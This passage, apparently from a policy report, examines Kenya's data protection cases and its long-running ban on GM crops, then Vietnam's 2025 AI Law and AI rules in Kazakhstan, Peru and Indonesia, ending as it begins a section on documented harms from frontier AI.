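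The regulator's contribution was mixed. In the Huduma case the Commissioner was on the government's side and told the court that the applicants should have come to her first and that the Act did not cover data collected before it took effect. In the Worldcoin case her office could not make the company obey, but its record of every letter and missed requirement largely decided the case. The groups that sued would have struggled to assemble that record themselves.

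A state can act against a foreign company without a data protection agency. TV47 lists Indonesia, which had no such agency, among the countries that have taken action against Worldcoin. A ministry can suspend an unpopular project quickly, as Kenya's government did, but it is much less likely to act when the government holds the data, as with the Huduma Card and the Surabaya data centre. In those cases people need a court or regulator that ministers can't easily overrule, and someone with the right to bring a complaint.

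### Do the laws change what firms do?

Two court cases can't show how ordinary companies behave, and measurements are scarce outside rich countries. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on how privacy laws work in practice, draws many of its examples from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. One study it covers looked at 42 libraries, ready-made code that developers put into Android apps, that were taking data from other libraries in the same app. Only one stopped after the regulation took effect. Users can't see this practice and regulators rarely look for it, so the result probably understates the regulation's effect on more visible conduct. It is still discouraging, because European regulators have far more money than most.

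Evidence from poorer countries includes *State of Security and Privacy Practices of Top Websites* (2021), which examined leading websites in the East African Community, partly to help lawmakers see how far site operators complied. It covers only one point in time, so it cannot separate the effect of a law from what the operators would have done anyway. A website in Nairobi may have a privacy notice because of Kenya's Act, because of the Brussels effect, or because its designer copied a template.

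The loan apps would allow a better test. An Android app has to declare that it wants to read the user's contacts, and archives keep old versions of many apps. A researcher could count how many Kenyan lenders' apps asked for contacts before the Act, after it, and after the Commissioner began issuing fines. The same counts for lenders' apps in a similar country with no such law would provide a comparison. The comparison would have to stop in early 2023 or account for Google's worldwide ban that year on personal-loan apps in its store reading contacts.

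## What did precaution cost and prevent with genetically modified crops?

Unlike many data protection laws, Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 had a regulator that started work soon after parliament voted. By 2012 the National Biosafety Authority had drawn up four sets of rules on genetically modified (GM) crops, though no Kenyan farmer was yet growing them for sale. That November the Cabinet overrode the regulator and banned GM food imports and open planting of GM crops because of one study of rats. The study's publisher retracted it about a year later, but the Cabinet did not decide to lift the ban until October 2022. Courts have since blocked that decision, and in 2026 Kenya is still refusing GM maize during a drought.

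### The crops, the fears and the treaty

Scientists make a GM crop by altering its DNA in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Bt maize and Bt cotton carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The gene lets the plants make a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

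Some people feared that eating these crops would cause cancer or allergies. Others expected pollen to carry the new genes into neighbouring fields, or insects to evolve resistance to the Bt protein. Farmers' groups worried about depending on companies that patent seed.

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000 to regulate trade in genetically modified organisms. Kenya has been a party since September 2003, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's official register. The Protocol covers only living organisms, so it applies to maize grain that could sprout but not to flour.

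Article 10 of *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Convention on Biological Diversity) covers organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The exporter must notify the importing state before the first shipment. Officials in that state have 270 days to approve the import, with or without conditions, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. They must give reasons unless they approve without conditions, and a missed deadline does not count as consent.

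Article 11 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2000), covers grain for eating, animal feed or milling, and has no system of advance notice. A government that approves such a crop at home tells the others through the Clearing-House, and each country decides under its own law whether to allow imports of the grain.

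Both articles let a state restrict an import even if scientists are unsure how much harm it might do. They go further than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration because they don't require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective. But they don't oblige a state to act, and decisions under Article 10 must rest on a scientific risk assessment.

### Kenya's law and Kenya's ban

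The judge in Kenya Law's *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023), a case about the end of the ban, explained how the Biosafety Act works. Anyone who wants to import, plant or sell a GM organism must apply to the Authority. Its staff identify traits that might do harm, estimate how likely and serious the harm is, and judge whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They publish a summary in at least two national newspapers, consult other agencies and decide within 150 days. If they remain uncertain, they can ask for more information or approve the organism and monitor it, and they can revoke an approval later. The Act is therefore precautionary, but it requires officials to assess each crop separately.

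The Cabinet did not use this procedure. On 19 September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published a paper reporting more tumours in rats fed herbicide-tolerant maize for two years. Kenya's public health minister, Beth Mugo, took it to the Cabinet, which imposed the ban on 8 November. Roy Mugiira, then head of the Authority, later swore that the ban was based only on this study. The law professor Patricia Kameri-Mbote, whom the judge quoted, writes that the president decreed the ban without consulting the Authority.

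The study used 200 rats in groups of ten, from a strain that often gets tumours in old age. If seven in ten untreated females of such a strain get tumours within two years, about 30% of groups of ten will have five or fewer rats with tumours, or nine or more, by chance alone. A difference of a few rats between two groups is therefore weak evidence that the food caused it.

The journal published more than two dozen critical responses in March 2013. It later retracted the paper, calling the findings inconclusive rather than incorrect, and another journal republished the work in 2014. Even a sound result would have been a poor basis for Kenya's ban, because the rats ate herbicide-tolerant maize, whereas Kenya's agricultural research organisation later asked to release Bt maize.

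### The courts take over

On 3 October 2022, during a drought, the Cabinet lifted the ban. Nine days later the Authority approved the Bt maize for planting and sale, more than seven years after the application. At least four petitions followed, and Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025) describes how they moved through the courts.

| Date | Court | Decision | Did the judges weigh the evidence on safety? |
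|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | High Court | Froze the lifting of the ban until it had heard expert witnesses | Not yet |
| October 2023 | Environment and Land Court | Dismissed the Law Society's case | No, because nobody had asked them to rule on it |
| November 2024 | High Court | Struck out the other petitions because the 2023 judgment had settled the issue | No |
| March 2025 | Court of Appeal | Froze the lifting of the ban again until it decides an appeal | No |

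The High Court justified its first order by the precautionary principle and the "global uncertainties surrounding GMOs". It meant to pause the policy until experts could testify, but it then struck out the petitions without hearing the experts on safety. DLA Piper Africa, a group of law firms, points out that the Court of Appeal's order did not decide the merits either. Kenyan courts have therefore twice stopped the policy so that evidence could be heard, and that hearing has not taken place.

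According to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025), the Court of Appeal judges did raise a concern similar to Collingridge's, that GM crops would be hard to regulate once they were widely adopted. This is a good argument about seed, which farmers can save and pass on, but a weaker one about grain that goes straight to a mill. During the southern African food crisis of 2002, several governments accepted GM maize as food aid on condition that it was milled first, and Kenya could set the same condition.

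The judge in the 2023 case found the Act's safeguards adequate, but held that anyone planting the maize also needed an environmental impact licence. A separate case now argues that the Act is unconstitutional, and by late 2025 the court in Kisumu had suspended the commercial release of Bt maize until it rules on the case.

Kenya's policy on GM crops is inconsistent in 2026. Cotton is the only GM crop farmers may grow commercially, and they grow it in 30 dry counties, according to The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026). The Authority first approved the cotton's release in 2016, while the ban was in force. Gitonga (2026) reports in *FAIRS Country Report Annual*, a guide for American exporters, that Kenya still enforces its import ban and asks for a certificate that food is not genetically engineered. Yet in July the Authority told customs officers to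 make sure that every GM import had its clearance, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Scientists have also found a way to avoid having their crops classed as GM. In May 2026 the Authority ruled that a banana edited to resist bacterial wilt is not a GM organism because it contains no foreign genetic material, according to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026). A researcher who wants to reach Kenyan farmers now has a strong reason to edit a plant's own genes rather than add one from another species. This may be the clearest way Kenya's rules are steering the technology, though it has little to do with which method is safer.

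### What did the delay cost?

The best-known estimates come from Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone Benefits of Important Food Crop Improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*. In their economic model, a government weighs a new crop's yearly gains against harm it fears would be irreversible. For Nigeria, they estimated that delaying an insect-resistant cowpea by one year would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. For Kenya, they estimated that Bt maize could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives if farmers had started growing it in 2006, as researchers had once expected.

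These figures depend on the modellers' guesses about how many farmers would buy the seed, how much more they would harvest, and how far the extra food would reduce malnutrition. An error in any of these guesses carries through to the number of lives, which helps explain why the highest Kenyan estimate is nine times the lowest.

The ban cannot account for the whole loss either. Parliament had not yet passed the Biosafety Act in 2006, and the ban began in 2012. Kenya's agricultural research organisation did not apply to release the maize until June 2015, and the plant inspectorate did not recommend the varieties until June 2021. The ban may have caused some of this delay, since there was little reason to hurry a crop that farmers were not allowed to grow, but regulators and researchers would have needed several of those years anyway.

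A headline in Eastleigh Voice's *Court of Appeal bars importation of GMO foods* puts the cost of Kenya's delayed rollout at 4.1 billion shillings a year, about $32 million. If that is roughly right, the cost is well under a dollar a year per Kenyan, but it would fall mostly on farmers whose crops are attacked by caterpillars and on families who spend much of their income on maize.

*Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) reports the argument of GM crop critics that Kenya's yields are low mainly because soils are poor and farmers use little fertiliser. That is a reason to expect modest gains from Bt maize, which only protects what is already growing. If caterpillars eat a tenth of every crop, a farmer who could harvest 6 tonnes from a hectare saves 0.6 tonnes, while one who could harvest 1.5 tonnes saves 0.15. This is a good argument for spending public money on soil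 first, but not for banning the seed.

Kenya's ban on importing GM maize costs most when harvests are poor. Sihlobo (2026) writes in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports* that the country may need to import about two million of the four million tonnes of maize it will use in 2026–27. Kenyans eat white maize, and South Africa, one of the few large exporters, grows mostly GM varieties. Sihlobo is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and chief economist of its agribusiness chamber, so he has an interest in selling the grain. Kenya can also buy conventional maize from its neighbours, so the ban probably raises prices more than it causes shortages, though that would change if drought hit those neighbours too.

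Makers of animal feed also complain. Joseph Karuri, who chairs their association, says in Science Africa's *Kenya’s GMO Resistance Threatens Future of Livestock Farming* that more than 90 percent of the soya and maize on international markets is GM, and considerably cheaper. He too has an interest, but the trade magazine Oils & Fats International reports that some companies had already taken steps to import when the Court of Appeal stopped them. Firms do not usually take such steps unless they expect to save money.

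### What did it prevent?

Precaution probably prevented very little harm to health. For the 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a committee of the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. The committee found no sign that the food had raised rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes or allergies, though it acknowledged that such comparisons could miss a small or slow effect. It also found no sign that GM crops had made American yields rise faster than before.

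The European Union funded a test of Séralini's result, in which researchers fed larger groups of rats the same type of maize for two years and found no harm. But in the 2023 case, the Law Society of Kenya cited a statement, signed by more than 300 scientists, academics and lawyers, that denied any scientific consensus on safety. The signatories argued that the evidence was scarce and contradictory, which is not evidence of harm, and their argument is less convincing after the longer rat trials.

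The environmental worry is harder to dismiss. Florence Muturi, the Law Society's chief executive, told the court that nobody could clean up stray genes in a country where small farmers save and exchange seed. She is probably right, but a neighbour's maize that picks up a Bt gene is not obviously more dangerous than the original crop. The spread of genes would matter most to a farmer who wanted to sell maize as non-GM, and that farmer might also have trouble getting compensation. The judge counted Kenya as a party to the Protocol's supplementary agreement on liability, but the Clearing-House lists it as a non-party.

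Muturi also warned that farmers could infringe a patent without knowing it, citing Percy Schmeiser, a Canadian canola grower whom the seed company Monsanto sued. His case is a poor example because the Canadian courts found that he had saved and planted seed that he knew, or should have known, was resistant to weedkiller. He lost on the patent but did not have to pay Monsanto anything.

Control over seed is a real issue in Kenya, but it long predates GM maize, because multinational companies already sell much of the hybrid seed. Until recently, farmers faced up to two years in prison and a fine of a million shillings for sharing uncertified seed, according to AP's *Kenyan court declares law banning seed sharing unconstitutional*. A High Court judge struck down those penalties in November 2025. That ruling did more for farmers' independence than a ban on imported food could.

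Trade with Europe also gave Kenya a reason for caution, but it applied to few exports. EU law requires labels on food with more than a trace of authorised GM material and bars unauthorised types. Kenya's main exports to Europe are tea, cut flowers, coffee and vegetables, few of which could pick up genes from GM maize. Baby corn could, because it is the same species, and the Law Society argued that baby corn exporters would have to pay for tests. Requiring a minimum distance between GM maize and baby corn fields would deal with that problem more cheaply than a national ban.

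### Two countries that went ahead

South Africa passed its law on GM organisms in 1997, and farmers there were planting Bt maize by 1998. Millions of South Africans have since eaten GM white maize as a staple, much as Kenyans would, with no documented harm to their health. This wasn't a designed experiment, so it can't rule out small effects.

By 2007 researchers had found African stem borers, caterpillars that tunnel into maize stalks, surviving on Bt maize. To prevent this, farmers are supposed to plant a refuge of conventional maize nearby. The few borers that survive on Bt plants will then mostly mate with ordinary moths from the refuge, and most of their offspring will still die on Bt maize. Many South African farmers planted no refuge. Seed companies eventually replaced the original type, MON 810, with maize that makes two different proteins.

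Kenya's regulator approved MON 810 maize in 2022. The same borer lives in Kenya's highlands, so fifteen years of caution had not led Kenya to a product that avoided the best-documented problem. Waiting helps a country only if it uses the time to study what happens elsewhere. Small Kenyan farms that grow several kinds of maize side by side might provide refuges without any rule, but this would need monitoring.

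Burkina Faso began growing Bt cotton commercially in 2008, and within about six years the crop covered most of the country's cotton area. Yields rose and farmers sprayed less. But the fibres were shorter than those of the local varieties, and buyers paid less for the cotton. The cotton companies, which supplied the seed and sold the crop, lost money and went back to conventional cotton in 2016.

Both sides in Kenya describe Burkina Faso's experience imprecisely. The Law Society told the court that farmers had abandoned the seed over its price and quality, but it was the companies that decided to drop it. DLA Piper Africa lists Burkina Faso among the adopters that Kenya meant to join in 2022, though Burkina Faso had stopped growing the crop six years earlier. The failure was commercial, and a safety review would not have caught it. The companies could reverse it within a few seasons because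 they controlled the seed. That would be much harder with maize that farmers save and swap.

### Why a temporary ban lasted ten years

The Cabinet had meant its ban to last only until experts reviewed the science on human health. A taskforce under Professor Kihumbu Thairu delivered its report in 2014, after the journal had retracted the Séralini paper. The government never published the report, so nobody outside government could tell whether the condition for ending the ban had been met.

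No official had a duty to act on the report either. The Authority had the expertise but could not overturn a Cabinet decision. Ministers risked nothing by leaving the ban in place, but any minister who proposed lifting it would have been blamed for a later scare. Those who stood to gain, such as farmers who had never seen Bt maize, did not know what they were missing. Opponents were organised, and by 2015 a small farmers' group had gone to court over the prospect that the government would lift the ban. Their objections had also shifted from cancer in rats to patents and seed, so the retraction did not weaken their case much.

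Secrecy about the taskforce's report then made the ban harder to end. In 2022 the Cabinet said it was following the taskforce's recommendation, and opponents replied that they had never seen the report. The judge rejected their complaint about access to information because nobody had asked for the report in writing.

If Kenya's ban had been set to expire after two years unless the health minister published the evidence and renewed it, it would have come up for renewal in November 2014, after both the retraction and the report. The minister would have had to defend the ban in public or let it lapse. If it had lapsed, the Biosafety Act would still have required a risk assessment of every GM crop. Bt maize would not have reached farmers for some years, and opponents would probably have sued anyway, but judges would have had a published report to weigh. Kenya might also have been able to import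 GM grain in the droughts that followed.

The Cartagena Protocol has a weaker version of this duty. Article 12 lets an exporter ask a state to reconsider a refusal when new scientific information appears, and officials must reply with reasons within 90 days. But this right covers only decisions on particular organisms that exporters have notified under Article 10. The Cabinet banned everything at once, outside the Act, so no exporter had a refusal to challenge when the rat study was retracted.

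## Why are developing states passing AI laws now, and can they apply them?

Several developing countries have passed AI laws, even though the most capable models come from abroad, mostly from American and Chinese companies, and don't pass through customs. Kenyan officials can keep GM maize out because it has to enter through a port or border post, but a clerk in Hanoi can use a foreign AI model over the internet. Vietnam's law is among the most detailed, and its officials have spent most of 2026 turning it into rules that companies can follow.

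### Vietnam legislates twice

In mid-2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which covers AI, semiconductors and digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. The law regulated AI in its fourth chapter, and Apolat Legal's *New points in the law on digital technology industry* (2026) calls it the first Vietnamese statute to do so. The news site VietNamNet reported that from 1 January 2026 companies would have to mark AI-generated products and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

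The assembly replaced that chapter before it took effect. Le and Do report in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law* that the government prepared a separate AI bill in less than three months. The assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025, on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The new law can't have been a response to how the earlier AI rules worked, because nobody had yet had to follow them.

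In LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), Article 33 annuls the whole fourth chapter of the digital industry law, which contained the earlier AI rules, and four shorter provisions elsewhere. The chapter therefore applied for two months. This supports Baker McKenzie's account that the new law replaces the earlier rules entirely, whereas Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that they continue to apply alongside it. The firms may disagree because the rest of the digital industry law survives, and AI companies can still claim the incentives it offers.

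The change also seems to have postponed some duties. The old chapter required a chatbot already running in January 2026 to identify itself. The new law gives its operator until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if the chatbot works in healthcare, education or finance.

### Three tiers of risk

The AI Law sorts systems by the damage they could do. A high-risk system could significantly damage people's lives, health or rights, or the national interest. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. For example, a program that decides by itself who gets a bank loan is high-risk, a chatbot that customers might mistake for a human agent is medium-risk, and a spam filter is low-risk.

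Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, even if someone else built it. Providers classify their own systems, and for any system in the upper two tiers they must prepare a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch.

A provider of a high-risk system must also manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can supervise it and intervene. Each system must be checked against these requirements before launch. An approved outside body must check some systems, and providers may check the rest themselves.

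A provider files a declaration online and automatically receives an identification code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The ministry does not approve the classification in advance, which spares Vietnam the kind of queue that formed when Kenya began licensing digital lenders. But a mistaken or dishonest classification may go unnoticed until an inspection.

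Vietnam's AI law prohibits certain acts but has no equivalent of the EU's category of AI systems too dangerous to allow. For example, it prohibits using simulated people or events to deceive the public deliberately and systematically, but only if the deception causes serious harm. The prohibition therefore punishes misuse without ruling out any product in advance.

### Filling in the details

Baker McKenzie describes the AI Law as a framework law, and most of its working rules came later.

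| In force | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Law 134/2025 | Risk tiers, main duties and liability |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142/2026 | Classification, notification, labels and incident reports |
| 15 August 2026 | Decision 33/2026 | List of 46 high-risk systems |
| 22 December 2026 | Decree 401/2026 | Fines in the digital technology industry |

The ministry opened its online portal for company notifications on 28 August, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), an article in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. For almost six months before that, anyone launching a new medium-risk or high-risk system had to notify the ministry through a portal that was not yet available. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that officials had not announced any formal alternative.

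Six months is still quick compared with the wait in Indonesia, which does not yet have a data protection agency. Vietnam avoided that delay by giving the work to an existing ministry.

Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems on 30 June. According to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026), 31 of the 46 systems concern transport, such as software that controls vehicles without human oversight or directs traffic signals. Seven concern ethnic and religious affairs, including programs that score applications for state benefits and allocate budgets. The others include surgical robots, software that ranks pupils, and systems that carry out large bank transfers automatically.

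Government bodies are likely to run many of these systems, so the ministry will have to inspect other parts of the state. Agencies must publish an impact assessment, without state secrets, for any high-risk system they operate. The law does not cover systems used only for defence or security. In Kenya, a national identity card was stopped over a missing assessment because an outside group could take the government to court. Few independent groups could bring such a case in Vietnam, a one-party state.

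The assembly left fines to a decree as well. Decree 401 sets a maximum of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million, or a little under $8,000, for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree's starting date is 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). It covers the digital technology industry, but the assembly has removed the AI chapter from that industry's law, so it is unclear whether officials can use the decree to fine someone who breaks the AI Law. If they can, fines of that size would hardly matter to a multinational, though they would matter to a start-up.

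VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that the government's plans for 2026 also included a second decree to set up the fund, a list of datasets for AI development and a national ethics framework. Vietnam has shown that it can write rules quickly, but it will face a harder task in 2027, when the grace periods end and the ministry has to inspect systems already in use.

### Growth, sovereignty and being first

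Vietnamese officials justified the AI Law mostly in terms of economic growth and national standing. *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2025) quotes a statement that the law was "an urgent requirement" for carrying out the resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, and reports the aim of making the country more competitive. In Hạo Thiên's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, the deputy director of a state institute for digital technology calls the law a statement of Vietnam's commitment to mastering technology and protecting its people, security and sovereignty.

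Being early was also a source of pride. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) notes that no other country in Southeast Asia had a comprehensive AI law in force. Le and Do see the Brussels effect in the risk tiers of Vietnam's law, though they describe the law as favourable to innovation.

The text matches these motives. Seven of its 35 articles set out the risk tiers and their duties, while ten promote Vietnamese AI, with a development fund, vouchers for computing power and support for models that work in Vietnamese and in ethnic minority languages. One of those ten may steer the market more than the risk rules do. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors, once the prime minister has listed them, to run on state-coordinated national infrastructure. Depending on how officials interpret this, a foreign cloud company could lose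 customers such as hospitals or power grid operators.

There were already harms to address, despite this emphasis on growth. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026), Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants at the University of Melbourne, write that in developing countries biased software already distorts credit decisions, people use deepfakes in violence against women, and facial recognition operates without legal authority. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these harms are in a particular country.

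Vietnam's law is therefore early in some areas but not in others. Its rules on deepfakes and automated lending respond to harms that people have already suffered, at least abroad. Its rules on driverless vehicles and AI-guided surgery deal mostly with products that few Vietnamese people have encountered. Officials could draw on some foreign experience with these products too, but they chose the 46 entries largely by predicting where a failure would do the most damage.

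### Kazakhstan, Peru and Indonesia

Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 18 January 2026, six weeks before Vietnam's. It bans certain kinds of system, including those that manipulate people without their knowledge or score them on their social behaviour, and it requires labels on AI-generated content. Its fines are small. If nobody in the country sells the banned systems, a ban like this imposes little burden, but it will also be hard to show that it changed anything.

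Peru began by promoting AI with Law 31814 of July 2023, which declared the development and use of AI to be in the national interest and set out general principles. Companies had few concrete duties until September 2025, when the government issued detailed regulations that prohibit some uses, treat others as high-risk and phase in the duties by sector. By then, generative AI had spread and the EU had passed its AI Act, so the officials who wrote the regulations knew more than legislators had in 2023. The delay hurt Peruvians only if such duties would have prevented harms they suffered in those two years.

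Indonesia has chosen presidential regulations for AI, which don't need a vote in parliament but can't create criminal offences. The communications ministry drafted one on AI ethics and another on a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029. According to Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, both drafts were with the State Secretariat, which handles the president's official documents, in late June 2026, and the president had signed neither. It is unclear whether he has signed either since then.

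Juwita reports that the drafts set broad principles while trying to attract investment in talent and infrastructure, and that large American technology companies were putting pressure on the government. Those companies are also among the most likely investors. A government that wants a company to build a data centre has a reason to listen when the company objects to a rule, so the desire for investment can both speed up an AI law and weaken it.

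Companies sometimes influence these documents from the start. Chowdhury and Das write that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the strategy was guided by a Google report recommending that public bodies take a cloud-first approach. The recommendation may be sound, but Google sells cloud services, so Nigerian officials needed independent advice. South Africa had a similar problem when the American company SBC helped draft its telecommunications law.

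| Country | Form | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Statute, decrees and a list | In force; existing systems have until 2027 | Risk tiers, notification, labels, support for industry |
| Kazakhstan | Statute | In force since January 2026 | Bans, labels, small fines |
| Peru | Statute of 2023, regulations of 2025 | Duties phased in by sector | Promotion first, then prohibited and high-risk uses |
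| Indonesia | Two draft presidential regulations | Unsigned in late June 2026 | Ethical principles and a roadmap |

### Money, staff and missing offices

Rwanda approved a national AI policy in April 2023 that would cost an estimated $76.5 million to carry out over five years. Chowdhury and Das report that the government had raised $1.2 million as of 2023, less than 2 percent of that amount. It may have raised more since, but when they wrote in April 2026, the Responsible AI Office meant to run the policy had still not opened.

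Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026, and the office planned in the strategy does not exist. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI ethics council that still did not exist in April 2026, so the ethics regulation would be the government's second attempt to address AI ethics.

Bangladesh has the most ambitious plan. Its early 2026 draft AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, a national language model and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das, who know the civil service from the inside, expect one of the new bodies to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry division, most of whom have never worked on machine learning. Some of the government's main databases can't yet exchange information with one another.

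Most of these examples are strategies and policies, not laws, so they are weaker evidence about AI laws than the essay's title suggests. Failing to fund a strategy disappoints people, but it does not leave any company's legal duty unenforced.

The AGILE Index 2025 scores AI governance in 40 countries. Chowdhury and Das report that middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 points on the capacity to implement regulation. But one can't predict how any one country will do from that average. Vietnam, a middle-income country, issued its main decree and its high-risk list within four months of its law taking effect, while only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally named their enforcement bodies by a deadline in August 2025.

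Most ministries have lawyers who can write AI rules, but enforcing Vietnam's rules takes people who can read a provider's risk assessment for a surgical robot and notice what it leaves out. The EU's AI Office has about 140 staff. Vietnam's law allows outside assessors, but someone in the ministry still has to judge whether they are competent.

### Should they legislate anyway?

Chowdhury and Das don't think developing countries should wait, because the harms are building up now. They want governments to commit first to databases that work together, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before their offices start using AI, and a focus on two or three sectors.

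Vietnam meets some of these conditions. It has one main regulator, and its strictest rules apply to a fixed list, two-thirds of which is transport. But its labelling and incident rules cover the whole economy, which is a lot to supervise.

The main worry about an unenforceable law is that it could mislead citizens into thinking they are protected and investors into thinking there is a working regulator. A patient who wrongly believes an inspector has checked the hospital's software may be less careful. Unenforced duties also fall hardest on honest companies, which pay to comply while their competitors don't. Vietnam tries to reduce this burden by giving small firms free templates and help with the cost of assessments.

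Still, a dormant statute can become useful later, as Uganda's data protection law did. A law also gives officials the authority to act quickly when something goes wrong, if its duties are simple enough for an ordinary official or judge to check. It is much easier to check whether a company registered a system or labelled a video than whether its training data was good enough.

This is a reason to start with a few checkable duties and give them to a body that already exists. Bangladesh would instead create seven new bodies, each of which needs a budget, a head and trained staff before it can protect anyone. Waiting for perfect institutions would also be a mistake, because a ministry learns a good deal about inspection by doing it.

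### Models built abroad

The hardest problem for any of these laws is that the companies training the most capable models are abroad. According to the Vietnamese website index.vn, Decree 142 requires providers to classify AI systems, but not models unless they are components of a specific system. If an American company trains a model and a firm in Hanoi builds a tutoring app on it, the Hanoi firm is the provider and has to classify the app, but if the American company offers its own chatbot in Vietnam under its own name, it becomes the provider.

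A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins found that Decree 142 does not explain how these requirements apply to services sold across borders. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*, the government also left a proposed local operations requirement out of the final decree. The omission probably makes Vietnam more attractive to foreign companies, but it leaves officials with fewer local operations to act against if a company ignores them.

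Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems covers particular uses, such as ranking pupils or directing traffic. It has no category for general-purpose models, or for models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The rules may therefore make a bank or a school more careful about how it uses a frontier model, but they do little to change the model itself.

Much of the responsibility falls on local users. If a hospital in Da Nang uses a high-risk foreign system exactly as the rules require and the system still injures a patient, the hospital has to pay compensation. It can recover the money from the provider or developer only if an agreement between them allows it. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a clause with a multinational, but a provincial hospital probably can't. The rule gives injured people someone nearby to claim from, but it may discourage careful hospitals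 from using AI that would help their patients.

Officials can also demand that a company suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. This threat should work better against a famous AI company than blocking has worked against Indonesia's illegal lenders, because a famous company can't easily come back under a new name. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are harder to recall. If a developer withdraws a model, copies on Vietnamese servers keep working, and officials have to find each organisation that runs a copy.

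Vietnam may also benefit from rules made elsewhere. Decree 142 accepts documents written to equivalent international standards, so a company that already complies with EU law can reuse some of its paperwork. If such a company marks its AI-generated videos everywhere because Europe requires it, Vietnam's labelling rule adds little. The rule matters more for companies that don't sell in Europe, or that mark their videos only for European users.

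A small country can get the most out of the duty to report incidents, because it doesn't depend on the foreign company's cooperation. Under Vietnam's Decree 142, both the provider and the organisation using the system must report a serious incident, within 72 hours if it is urgent and within five working days otherwise. They must also keep the relevant logs and follow up within 15 days. A Vietnamese hospital using an American system therefore has to report a serious failure even if the developer doesn't.

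Such reports could show the ministry how foreign models fail in Vietnamese, or with patients whose records differ from the models' training data. Because AI research is concentrated in so few countries, hardly anyone else is likely to look for these failures. But the law's description of the portal mentions publishing assessment results and penalties, not incident reports. Unless the ministry chooses to release the reports, researchers in Hanoi and governments whose hospitals use the same models may never see them.

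## How much is known about harm from frontier AI, and what have lawmakers done?

If Vietnam's rules work, its hospitals and schools will report how foreign AI models fail in use. Most of what anyone knows about the models themselves comes from the few companies that build them and the few outsiders they give access to.

As of December 2026, evidence of harm from frontier AI varies widely in quality. Some harms have identifiable victims. Tests and audits have also found behaviour that did little damage but might do more in a stronger model or a different setting. For the gravest outcomes, such as an engineered epidemic or AI systems that nobody can control, there are only arguments and forecasts.

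The International AI Safety Report 2026 found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for risks from future models it relied on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It used evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the many developments since.

### Harm that has already happened

Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never agreed to them. The report describes these harms as well documented but has little systematic data on how common or severe they are. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights the report's explanation that the harms spread because many of the tools are free or cheap, need no technical skill and can hide the user's identity. Any count is probably too low, because people are often ashamed to report sexual images of themselves, and someone who loses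 money to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned.

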